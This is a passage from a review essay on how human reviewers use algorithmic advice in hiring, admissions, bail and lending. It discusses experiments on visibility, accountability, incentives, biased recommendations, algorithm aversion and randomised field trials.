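| | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Over 50 images, a worker in public switched about two fewer times and made one or two more mistakes. The small difference in first answers could easily be due to chance.

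Workers in public took about two seconds longer over their first answers. Visibility made them more likely to reject the AI's advice but no better at picking out its errors. Almog checked this with a simulation that randomly rejected 14 per cent of the recommendations that workers in the private condition had accepted. This reduced the private workers' gain in accuracy from the AI to 20.4 percentage points, almost the same as the 20.3 points that workers gained in public.

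Workers rejected too many recommendations even in private. Accepting every recommendation would have made them 85 per cent accurate, but they scored about 6 points lower in private and almost 3 points lower still when they were watched. Most of the shortfall must therefore have another cause, and overconfidence is the one usually suspected.

Almog also tried to find out what the workers feared. After the sorting, he offered each of them public feedback for their Upwork profile and let them choose whether it would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. In the public conditions he added that the feedback would show whether they had relied on the AI more than the average worker. In private, 11.9 per cent chose confidence, compared with 25.8 per cent in public. His wording may explain some of that increase, because he also reminded the workers in the public conditions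 that heavy reliance might concern future employers and that the praise they chose could help. But the increase is consistent with the answers to a later questionnaire. Asked what mattered most to employers in general, 284 workers put effort first and confidence last, but for work with AI they put confidence first.

Almog expected the reassurance about workers' records to ease these fears by showing workers that the specialist already thought well of them. But the workers who received it switched as rarely as the other public group. Many said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they had tried to meet those expectations by using the AI less.

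The workers' fear of a penalty was reasonable, judging by how they scored each other. Almog asked 93 rehired workers from the public conditions to score 20 colleagues' profiles, each showing accuracy and reliance on the AI. Each scorer was then matched with one of these colleagues, with higher scores making a match more likely, and part of the scorer's pay depended on that colleague's accuracy. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, but an extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Switching to the AI's answer on three more images lowered a colleague's score slightly more than getting one image wrong. The effect of reliance was statistically significant for 70 of the scorers, and 69 of those penalised it.

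In Almog's model, such a penalty changes when a worker should switch to the AI's answer. If nobody can see whether she relies on the AI, she should switch whenever she is less than 85 per cent sure of her own answer. If each switch counts against her 0.36 times as much as a mistake, she should switch only when she is less than 49 per cent sure. When she is between 49 and 85 per cent sure, switching would make her more accurate but lower her score.

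These results fit Weitzner's prediction that people override more when an employer can compare their answers with the algorithm's. But pay isn't the whole explanation. In a companion experiment by Almog, people with no financial reason to care what an observer thought of them still used the AI less, which reduced their chance of a bonus. A reviewer with a secure job might do the same.

Hiring differs from image sorting in ways that could weaken or reverse the effect. In the experiment, the AI was more accurate than any worker alone, the specialist saw everyone's full accuracy, and nobody got into trouble for mislabelling an image. The warehouse manager's boss sees outcomes only for the people the manager hires, and she may face serious consequences if she overrides a "reject" and the hire turns out badly. The experiment is good evidence that visibility can encourage overrides, but it left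 out the blame that could discourage them. Elected judges face both pressures, although scrutiny and career stakes rise together as an election approaches.

### Having to answer for decisions

Psychologists had studied accountability as a way to reduce automation bias long before Almog's experiment. Skitka reports that only one student in the simulated flights described earlier resisted all six of the aid's false instructions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants that they would have to account for their performance. Those held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed fewer false instructions.

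The experimenter's presence may have contributed to this. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that the researcher stayed in the room as an authority figure in earlier studies, and that people tend to comply with authority. He had 40 people play a simulation game with no authority figure in the room. He told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of his eleven measures, and all three were about how people played. They didn't differ significantly in how ready they felt to justify their decisions, so it's hard to say whether accountability caused the differences in play. Telling people that nobody is collecting data may also make them take a game less seriously.

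*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a test in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. This is consistent with accountable students checking the aid's output themselves.

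Professional pilots responded differently in *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. They flew scenarios in which they could miss events or follow false cues, and imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who felt this way also made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that feeling accountable makes pilots check more, because a conscientious pilot might both feel accountable and check the instruments.

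One plausible reason for the difference is that pilots already answer for their flying every working day, so an experimenter's request adds little, whereas students start with nobody to answer to. Recruiters and judges are more like the pilots, so a general announcement that they are accountable may affect them less than the student experiments suggest.

The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. Under outcome accountability they answer for how a decision turned out, and under process accountability for how they reached it. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that process accountability is more likely to produce careful, self-critical thought. Wilkins, citing the same review, adds that accountability helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know their audience.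 People who know their audience's opinion can agree with it without thinking the decision through.

The choice between accountability for outcomes and accountability for process matters more in hiring than in a simulated cockpit, where the experimenter knows every right answer. A warehouse manager who is accountable for outcomes answers only for her bad hires, because no one sees how the applicants she rejected would have performed, so she raises her threshold for hiring. If she is accountable for her process instead, her boss can pull ten files at random, including rejections, and ask what she read and whom she phoned. This could still fail if she knows her boss favors the software, because "I followed the recommendation" might then be enough of an explanation.

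### Larger rewards

In the effort models, larger rewards reduce errors because a check usually finds the right answer. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether very large rewards improve answers to questions known for misleading people. The participants were 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for unusually high stakes. A correct answer earned some students $1.30 and others $130, which was more than the median participant's monthly income.

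In one of the easier questions, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but the correct answer is 5. Other tasks tested whether people could work out which facts would disprove a rule, combine a test result with background statistics, or ignore an irrelevant number when making an estimate.

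Students with $130 at stake took about 40 per cent longer to answer. They did significantly better on only one of the six tasks, the bat-and-ball problem, and the improvement was modest. Between 40 and 90 per cent of their answers were still wrong, depending on the task. The experiment was large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, again depending on the task. Before the results were known, 68 economists and students with relevant training had predicted that performance would improve by about 25 per cent when the bonus rose from $1.30 to $130.

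One of these tasks resembles reading an algorithm's output. Enke and colleagues framed it as a problem about breast cancer, but the same numbers could describe software that looks for forged qualifications. Suppose that 1 per cent of applicants are forgers, and the software flags 80 per cent of forgers and 9.6 per cent of honest applicants. Out of 10,000 applicants, it flags 80 forgers and about 950 honest people, so a flagged applicant has roughly an 8 per cent chance of being a forger. Most people guess far too high because they neglect how rare the problem is. A reviewer who makes this mistake will refuse many honest applicants, and a bonus for accuracy may make her think longer without changing her decisions.

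Presenting the problem differently seems to help more. The share of answers that came close to the right one was 11 per cent when the question used percentages and 26 per cent when it used counts of people and a diagram. Enke and colleagues also found tentative signs that the large bonus helped more in the easier format, which would make sense if effort helps only once people can see how to solve a problem.

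The students had nothing to look up, whereas a recruiter can often settle a doubt by opening a file or phoning a referee. Higher pay should therefore do most to prevent mistakes that come from not looking, such as those of the students who ignored their gauges, and less to help a reviewer who looks carefully at a score but misunderstands it.

Most research on AI advice uses far smaller rewards than Enke's larger bonus. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers, the latest from 2023, in which online crowd workers made decisions with help from AI. Of the 88 papers that described a payment scheme, 47 combined a basic fee with a bonus, and most of the others paid only a fee. One study paid everyone a flat $2.50, and another paid $1 plus up to $1 more for accurate forecasts. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amount.

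Kaur and colleagues warn that payment, rather than the seriousness of the imagined decision, can become a participant's main motive. A participant playing a bail judge for a flat $2.50 earns the same whatever happens to the defendant, and earns more per hour by finishing quickly. In the model from *When Thinking Pays Off*, a flat fee gives participants no reason to work out a case on their own unless they care about being right for its own sake.

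Low motivation can bias a study's results in either direction, depending on when participants see the AI's answer. If they see it before giving their own, accepting it is easiest, and the results will look like automation bias. If they have to answer first and may then revise, leaving their answer alone is often easiest, and the results will look like algorithm aversion.

A small bonus may not make participants try harder. The students in Nairobi spent almost the same time on questions with a $1.30 bonus as on questions with none. The questions without a bonus always came first, however, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the two bonuses. Crowd-work studies can still show how people respond to different displays or kinds of advice, but their estimates of how often people accept faulty advice are a poor guide to how often a judge or a recruiter would.

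### Graver consequences for other people

A participant's own earnings are also a poor substitute for the consequences a selection decision can have for someone else. In an experiment with 143 students in Germany, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) found that participants were less likely to choose the more accurate method when more depended on the decision (*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*).

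Each student imagined running a business that provided one of six services, and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry it out. Failure could have serious consequences in three of the services, which were driving passengers, reading medical scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matching couples for dates, selecting recipes and forecasting the weather. The algorithm always had a 70 per cent chance of success and the human experts 60 per cent. Students earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the humans cost them 40 cents on average.

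In the serious scenarios, 35 of 71 students chose the humans over the algorithm, compared with 21 of 72 in the trivial ones. Students also rated how serious the situation was on a ten-point scale. For each extra point, they were about 4 percentage points less likely to choose the algorithm, with a margin of error from roughly 0.5 to 7 percentage points.

Driving and weather forecasting differ in much more than how serious the consequences of an error are. Students may have known that computers already forecast the weather well and doubted that computers could drive, whatever success rates the instructions gave. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and a follow-up paper, *When it really matters* (2024), compares two situations that differ only in how severe the consequences could be. According to its full title, algorithm aversion occurs most often when it is most harmful.

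The evidence from decisions most like selection is less clear. Filiz and colleagues cite a study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova in which an algorithm's mistake could wrongly deny somebody a job or a loan. Making the consequences more serious did not change participants' aversion to the algorithm. But participants earned nothing for choosing well and had no clear evidence that the algorithm was the better option. Filiz and colleagues also cite a survey in which people were less willing to use algorithms to pre-select job applicants or judge creditworthiness than to check spelling, but respondents' answers had no consequences for them.

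Choosing who will provide a service is also more like an employer's decision to buy software than a reviewer's decision about one applicant. The warehouse manager can't opt out of the software. She sees its output on every file and has to decide how much weight to give it, which nobody in the German experiment had to do. The students also knew both success rates exactly, while she has to guess how good the software is and may well overrate her own judgement.

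Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had participants make simulated decisions about bail and loans. Seeing a risk score changed how much weight participants gave to risk. This effect is separate from helping people estimate risk more accurately, and the two can work against each other.

Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant has a 75 per cent chance of repaying. If she regards a default as twice as bad as turning away a good borrower, she needs at least a 67 per cent chance of repayment to lend, so she approves the loan. Suppose she instead sees a score that matches her estimate, but the screen's focus on default risk makes her regard a default as four times as bad. She now needs at least an 80 per cent chance and refuses the loan, even though she has learned nothing new about the applicant.

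Green and Chen's result casts doubt on McLaughlin and Spiess's case for showing reviewers the score alone, since a score can shift a reviewer's threshold even without a recommendation. Green and Chen's participants were not working judges or loan officers, whose habits, colleagues and official guidance might keep their thresholds steadier.

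## Experiments on screening job applicants

Dell'Acqua's effort model predicts that a reviewer checks fewer files as the AI improves. To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform and gave them AIs of different quality. Unlike Green and Chen's participants, these recruiters make selection decisions for a living.

### Better and worse advice

The recruiters charged their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to invite to interview, based only on mathematical ability. They could invite as many people as they liked. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that tests adults' skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at maths and could score every decision, including rejections.

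He randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or always. He told recruiters in the instructions how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications alone and then eight with the AI, learning after each one whether they had decided correctly. They then judged the remaining 32 without feedback. The main results come from these 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

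| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy adjusted for confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Except for the share of recruiters who followed the recommendation, each figure for an AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimate of that AI's effect.

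Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did better with the weaker AI than with the stronger one, but the evidence is thin. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point, or about a third of an application out of 32. If the two AIs had the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The evidence is stronger on the ten-point scale, where chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about one time in twenty. That scale also gives recruiters credit for being confident when right and doubtful when wrong, which helps an employer only if it acts on the doubts.

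The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the others did. They didn't click significantly more often, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about the same information. Recruiters with the stronger AI took almost as long as those without AI and clicked about as often. The weaker AI seems to have made people slower and perhaps more careful, but there is little sign here that the stronger one made them careless.

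Recruiters also rejected a lot of good advice, even though they were experienced professionals with money at stake. The effort model doesn't explain this behaviour, which is known as algorithm aversion. Those with the AI that was 85 per cent accurate could have gained about ten percentage points of accuracy by following all its recommendations. Those with the perfect AI had read that it was right more than 99 per cent of the time and had tried it on eight applications, but they still overrode about 15 per cent of its recommendations and lost part of their bonus as a result.

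The averages in the table also allow a rough estimate of how well recruiters told correct recommendations from mistakes. Recruiters followed 74 per cent of the stronger AI's recommendations and got about 74 per cent of decisions right, so they must have overridden about 52 per cent of its mistakes and 22 per cent of its correct recommendations. For the weaker AI, the same calculation gives about 95 per cent and 31 per cent. People who were right 72 per cent of the time on their own are unlikely to have spotted nearly every mistake unless the mistakes were obvious, which they may have been. The stronger AI was the best that about 400 software engineers had produced for an earlier study, while the weaker one combined two middling entries and may well have made mistakes on easier cases. If so, some of the weaker AI's apparent advantage came from its mistakes being easier to spot rather than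 from recruiters' effort.

The AI's effect also seems to have depended on recruiters' experience. Among recruiters who said they had considerable experience, the weaker AI raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 points and the stronger one by 1. For the others, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. The perfect AI raised accuracy by 11 points for experienced recruiters and 17 for the rest. Dell'Acqua attributes this pattern to experienced recruiters thinking for themselves, which helps with a poor AI and hurts with a perfect one. But the less experienced group had only 49 recruiters, roughly a dozen per condition, so the estimates for the two imperfect AIs are very uncertain.

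Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI but offered everybody the same bonus, so the idea that incentives explain the extra ten seconds comes from his model. Recruiters may instead have slowed down because they disagreed with the weaker AI more often and needed time to settle each disagreement. Changing the bonus while keeping the AI the same could separate these explanations. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people alert, but he didn't test this. A much larger bonus made the students in Nairobi take longer without improving most of their answers, which is a reason to doubt his suggestion.

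### Advice that favours one group

An AI can also favour applicants of one race or sex, and employers often rely on a human reviewer to correct this. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers do so. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants.

Each participant saw four screens, each with five résumés for one of 16 occupations, and had four minutes per screen to pick three candidates for interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, as indicated by the names and club memberships on their résumés. Wilson and colleagues gave these four candidates work histories that earlier raters had considered about equally good. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Anyone who picked three qualified people therefore had to choose two from one group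 and one from the other.

Participants saw no recommendations on the first screen. On the other three, they saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. Wilson and colleagues wrote the recommendations themselves to control the bias. Their senior author, Aylin Caliskan, says in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that real hiring data are almost impossible to get. The moderate bias towards White candidates matched what the team had measured in three real language models, and the moderate bias in the other direction was equally strong. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

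| Simulated AI | Participants favouring White candidates, high-paid jobs | Participants favouring White candidates, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Favoured White candidates about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Always favoured White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Favoured White candidates about a quarter of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Never favoured White candidates | 9% | 14% |

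Under moderate bias, participants favoured White candidates about as often as the AI did. Under severe bias, they did so less often than the AI, but by no more than about 15 points. People who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them to some extent. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-paid jobs, these people were about 45 per cent less likely to favour White candidates than they were without recommendations.

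This is good evidence that an AI's bias can pass through a human reviewer, but it doesn't test whether reviewers can spot bias. Since the four candidates were about equally qualified, nobody made a worse hire by accepting the recommendations. Each participant also saw only one severely biased screen, and someone who sees an AI recommend two White candidates once can't tell that it would do so every time. An employer could find the pattern by counting recommendations over several hundred applications.

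Participants also had little incentive to choose carefully, because Wilson and colleagues paid them a flat $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, with no bonus for good choices. Participants picked the unqualified candidate on 345 of the 2,300 screens (15 per cent), and Wilson and colleagues excluded those screens. They also excluded some early screens because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 for analysis. Recruiters who had to work with the people they chose might read more closely, although they could still follow the AI when candidates looked equally good.

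Wilson and colleagues also had participants take an implicit association test, either before or after the résumé task. The test timed how quickly they sorted words and pictures into paired categories of race and social status. Employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. Among participants who took the test first, the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-paid jobs was about 13 per cent higher, and the preference for Asian candidates for low-paid jobs was about 13 per cent lower.

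These figures are tentative. The order of the tasks significantly changed the overall pattern across high-paid and low-paid jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. This effect didn't vary detectably with the AI's bias, so the test may have made people's choices less stereotyped in general without helping them resist the AI. Participants' test scores didn't help predict their choices.

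### Professionals, fairness and company interests

For a similar experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 and told them whether their AI was likely to discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

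The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done two tasks. In one, which stood in for a job, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, which stood in for a loan, they received credit worth €4.30, saw it triple, and decided how much to give back. Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants. Those in human resources earned more if the person they hired had done more sums correctly, and that person received a wage of €4.30. Those in banking earned whatever their borrower had repaid.

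In an experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from one of two AIs. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it would not.

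Professionals were as likely to follow one AI as the other, so the warning made no detectable difference. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever one they had. Professionals with an AI earned no more than those who decided without one.

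This small influence still changed who got hired or received a loan. The professionals favoured women when they had no AI. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also made them choose Italians less often. The gender and nationality preferences they had stated beforehand affected their choices equally strongly in all three cases, so gender and nationality still influenced decisions after being removed from the AI.

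Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 participants who volunteered. The interviewees distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society, and saw it as their job to represent the employer's point of view. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

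In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the full report on the study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) conclude that reviewers often go along with an AI's bias when it suits their organisation's norms and aims. That is plausible, but the support for it comes from interviews with 13 volunteers, who may not be typical of the 1,411 professionals in the experiment. The experiment itself had no employer whose norms could vary. Its payment scheme did, however, resemble one side of the conflict between an organisation's aims and fairness. It rewarded the professionals only for their applicant's performance, so anyone who passed over a stronger applicant for the sake of fairness stood to earn less.

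The report recommends giving reviewers a way to justify their overrides. This could help an employer learn which overrides are based on information the AI lacked and which are based on prejudice. Requiring a written justification for every override, though, would create the burden that McLaughlin and Spiess describe. An employer could avoid that by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the reviewer had followed the AI.

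Wilson's participants followed the AI closely, while the European professionals nearly ignored it. One likely reason is that Wilson's candidates were about equally good, so a recommendation could break a tie. The applicants in the European study differed in age, education, income and interview score, and the professionals had listed what they were looking for before they saw any of them. The professionals were also confident in their own judgement, and when interviewed they said they were better than an AI at assessing people case by case. But the two experiments differ in so many ways that no single explanation is secure.

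### Handing over the decision

The recruiters and professionals could override the AI on every application. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) studied when people would let an algorithm decide for them. They recruited 744 people as workers and 754 as managers in the United States through Prolific. The workers took a short test of logical puzzles and another of counting zeros, then did a "job" that combined the two.

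Each manager studied the results of 20 workers and then made 20 choices between pairs of other workers, seeing only each worker's gender and scores on the first two tests. A manager earned £2 if the worker they had picked in one randomly chosen pair did better at the job. Afterwards, managers could let either their own choices or the algorithm's determine their pay.

The algorithm chose the better worker 67 per cent of the time and the managers 56 per cent, so keeping control cost the average manager about 22 pence. Only 34 per cent of managers handed the decision to the algorithm. Managers in another group first learned how many of their 20 choices had been correct and whether they had overestimated themselves. In that group, 50 per cent handed over the decision, and the increase came from managers who stood to gain from handing it over. Showing managers the algorithm's formula had no significant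 effect.

Dargnies and colleagues changed what managers knew about their own accuracy and kept the algorithm and the payoffs the same, so their result is strong evidence that overconfidence keeps people from using a better algorithm. Overconfidence might also explain some of the cases in which Dell'Acqua's recruiters rejected good advice. The recruiters got feedback on their first 12 decisions but were not told how their accuracy compared with the AI's.

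Workers, by contrast, earned 50 pence if they were hired, whether or not they were the better candidate. When asked whether a manager or the algorithm should choose between them and another worker, 47 per cent preferred the algorithm. Workers who rated their own performance more highly chose the algorithm more often. Men tended to choose a manager if they thought managers treated men more favourably than the algorithm did, as did women who thought managers treated women more favourably.

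When the algorithm ignored gender and workers knew this, the share who chose it rose to 59 per cent. Using gender had made the algorithm's predictions more accurate, because women did better at the job than men with the same test scores. But the algorithm favoured women too strongly. In the pairs that managers saw, women were the better workers 63 per cent of the time, while the algorithm picked them 85 per cent of the time and managers picked them 56 per cent. An employer who drops gender from an algorithm to win applicants' trust may therefore lose some accuracy, though probably less than the formula alone would suggest if it already favours one sex too strongly.

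### The price of a wrong rejection

The experiments differ in what the person deciding stood to lose by rejecting the wrong applicant:

| Study | Who decided | What affected their pay | Cost to them of a wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua | Freelance recruiters | Accuracy, up to $20 | Same as a wrong acceptance |
| Wilson and colleagues | Online participants | Nothing, flat fee | None |
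| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | The chosen applicant's performance | Lower pay if the other applicant was better |
| Dargnies and colleagues | Online participants | Picking the better worker, £2 | Loss of the £2 |

None of these experiments penalised a wrong acceptance more than a wrong rejection. When people must choose one of two applicants, turning down the better one and accepting the worse one are the same mistake. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could make the two errors separately, but he scored them the same. These payment schemes are sensible for measuring accuracy, but they remove the pressure that makes the warehouse manager want to be 80 per cent sure before she hires.

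That pressure would change how the manager used the same AIs. Suppose that half of all applicants are suitable and that the AI is equally accurate for suitable and unsuitable applicants. If the 75 per cent AI recommends "hire", the applicant has a 75 per cent chance of being suitable. One of Dell'Acqua's recruiters could reasonably accept that applicant without checking further, but the manager would have to investigate or refuse. If the AI recommends "reject", the chance that the applicant is suitable is 25 per cent, and she can refuse at once. With the 85 per cent AI, she is sure enough to follow a "hire" as well, so upgrading the AI could make her stop checking "hire" recommendations but would do little to change how she treats a "reject".

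The consequences for applicants were also small. Dell'Acqua's and Wilson's applicants weren't waiting for a job, and the workers in the other two studies stood to lose 50 pence or a few euros. The people making the decisions didn't have to explain a bad hire to a boss months later or defend overriding the software. Trials with real applicants can restore some of these consequences, but the experimenter then doesn't know how good the rejected applicants were.

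Dargnies and colleagues made managers more willing to use the algorithm by telling them how many of 20 choices they had got right. They could give this feedback because the workers the managers rejected had done the job too. The warehouse firm could only tell its manager how her hires had performed, and a flattering record might make her more confident in her own judgement.

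## Randomised trials inside working institutions

Researchers have also run trials inside working universities, recruitment firms, banks and courts, where reviewers make decisions about real people. They randomise what an algorithm shows the reviewers, or whether the reviewers see its output at all. Institutions seldom randomise how they pay or supervise staff, so most of these trials show how reviewers use algorithms under their existing incentives.

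### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether a score sways reviewers at a selective American university. They built two models that were about equally accurate but often disagreed about the same person, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The most direct test would be to show reviewers a flattering score for some applicants and a damaging one for others, but that would be unethical with real applicants.

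The university had made standardised tests optional during the pandemic, and applications had risen, so officers had more files to read and often lacked a test score. Both models estimated each applicant's chance of admission from past decisions, one using a single year of decisions and the other using two. Officers saw the estimate as a score from 1 to 10 and didn't know which model had produced it.

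The trial covered 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, of which the university accepted 5.4 per cent. The models' scores differed for 14,305 applicants (73 per cent), by an average of about two points.

For each of these applicants, let *H* be the higher of the two scores and *L* the lower. *Y*(*H*) is 1 if the university would admit the applicant when officers see the higher score, and 0 if it would not. *Y*(*L*) is the same for the lower score. Lee and colleagues wanted to know the average difference, which they call algorithmic sensitivity:

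E[*Y*(*H*) − *Y*(*L*)].

Officers saw only one of each applicant's two scores, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same applicant. But the score they saw was chosen at random, so applicants shown with their higher score were on average similar to those shown with their lower score. The difference between the two groups' admission rates therefore estimates how sensitive admission decisions are to the score.

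The university admitted about 4.4 per cent of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance, as the confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1. Lee and colleagues conclude that the trial rules out a substantial effect, which is fair if "substantial" means several percentage points. But the trial can't exclude a gain of 1.1 points, which would make an applicant with a 4 per cent chance of admission over a quarter more likely to get in.

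The difference in admissions did not grow with the gap between the two scores, although it should have if officers were relying on the score. Where the scores were three points apart, officers admitted about 4.0 per cent of applicants shown with the higher score and 1.6 per cent of those shown with the lower. Where they were five points apart, the figures were 0.4 and 4.7 per cent, the reverse of what would be expected. These figures correct the paper's breakdown, which, judging by the admission rates it lists, reverses the sign of the effect for applicants who scored higher under the first model. Some odd results are to be expected with so few admissions in each group.

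This null result can't show whether introducing scores changed who got in, because every officer saw a score for every applicant. Officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have relied on them in general while treating a 6 and an 8 as much the same. Lee and colleagues say their design can't separate these two explanations. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but they would have done so even if nobody had looked at it, because the models were trained to predict the university's decisions.

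The result also can't show that officers can tell good scores from bad ones, because an officer who ignores every score would be unaffected by either. A selective university weighs several aims at once and has no agreed list of the applicants it should have admitted, so nobody can say which of the two scores was wrong.

How the university used the scores probably matters too. They were meant to help officers decide which files to read early or look at again. They did not automatically admit, reject or reroute anyone, and officers saw no recommendation to "admit" or "refuse". In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a reviewer follows the algorithm partly because an error is worse for her if she went against a recommendation. An officer who turns down an applicant with a score of 8 has not gone against any recommendation, so she has less to fear, and if she accepts the applicant, the score gives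 her little protection from blame.

### A risk assessment for judges

Judges deciding on bail had more to lose from a visible mistake, and their algorithm did make recommendations. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This tool scores an arrested person's risk of missing court or committing a new offence, and the county paired the scores with a recommendation about release conditions. The trial randomised whether the judge received the assessment in each case. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards.

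Unlike the admissions trial, this one included a group of cases without an algorithm, so it tests whether having the assessment matters. In a later analysis of the same trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions to require cash bail. The algorithm's recommendations alone did worse than the judges.

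Albright's model predicts that a recommendation to release somebody should make judges more lenient by reducing the blame they would face. The small overall effect in Dane County doesn't support that prediction, but it isn't strong evidence against it either. Recommendations for release and for cash bail would push judges in opposite directions, so an average over all cases could hide both effects. The reduction in blame also depends heavily on who backs the recommendation. In Kentucky it was the state legislature, and a judge can more easily shift blame to a legislature than to a tool that her county is trying out in half its cases.

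### Recruiters with better information

The effects were larger in trials where AI gave recruiters information they would not otherwise have had than in trials with admissions officers and judges, who already had extensive files.

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Human recruiters made every selection decision after reviewing the interview and the applicant's scores on a language and reasoning test. About 70,000 people applied, and the main comparison between AI and human interviewers covers 53,660 of them, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting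 Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73 per cent of applicants interviewed by the AI and 8.70 per cent of those interviewed by a human. In a survey, the company's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would be worse and would lead to fewer offers and shorter employment.

These recruiters had no fixed number of places to fill from each batch and decided whether each applicant was good enough, so the threshold rule applies directly. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6 per cent more likely to start the job and 6 per cent more likely to be there a month later. This suggests that less strict recruiting was not the only reason for the extra offers, because on its own it should have made the extra hires weaker than the rest and lowered the average. A follow-up version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that hired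 workers were no less productive, although the productivity records don't cover every hire.

Better information is the more likely explanation. The AI covered more of the required topics on average, and Jabarian and Henkel found that its interviews contained more of the features that predicted an offer in human-led interviews. But the interviews also told applicants about the job, and people who understood it better may have been more likely to stay. In that case, recruiters' choices would not account for all of the improvement in retention.

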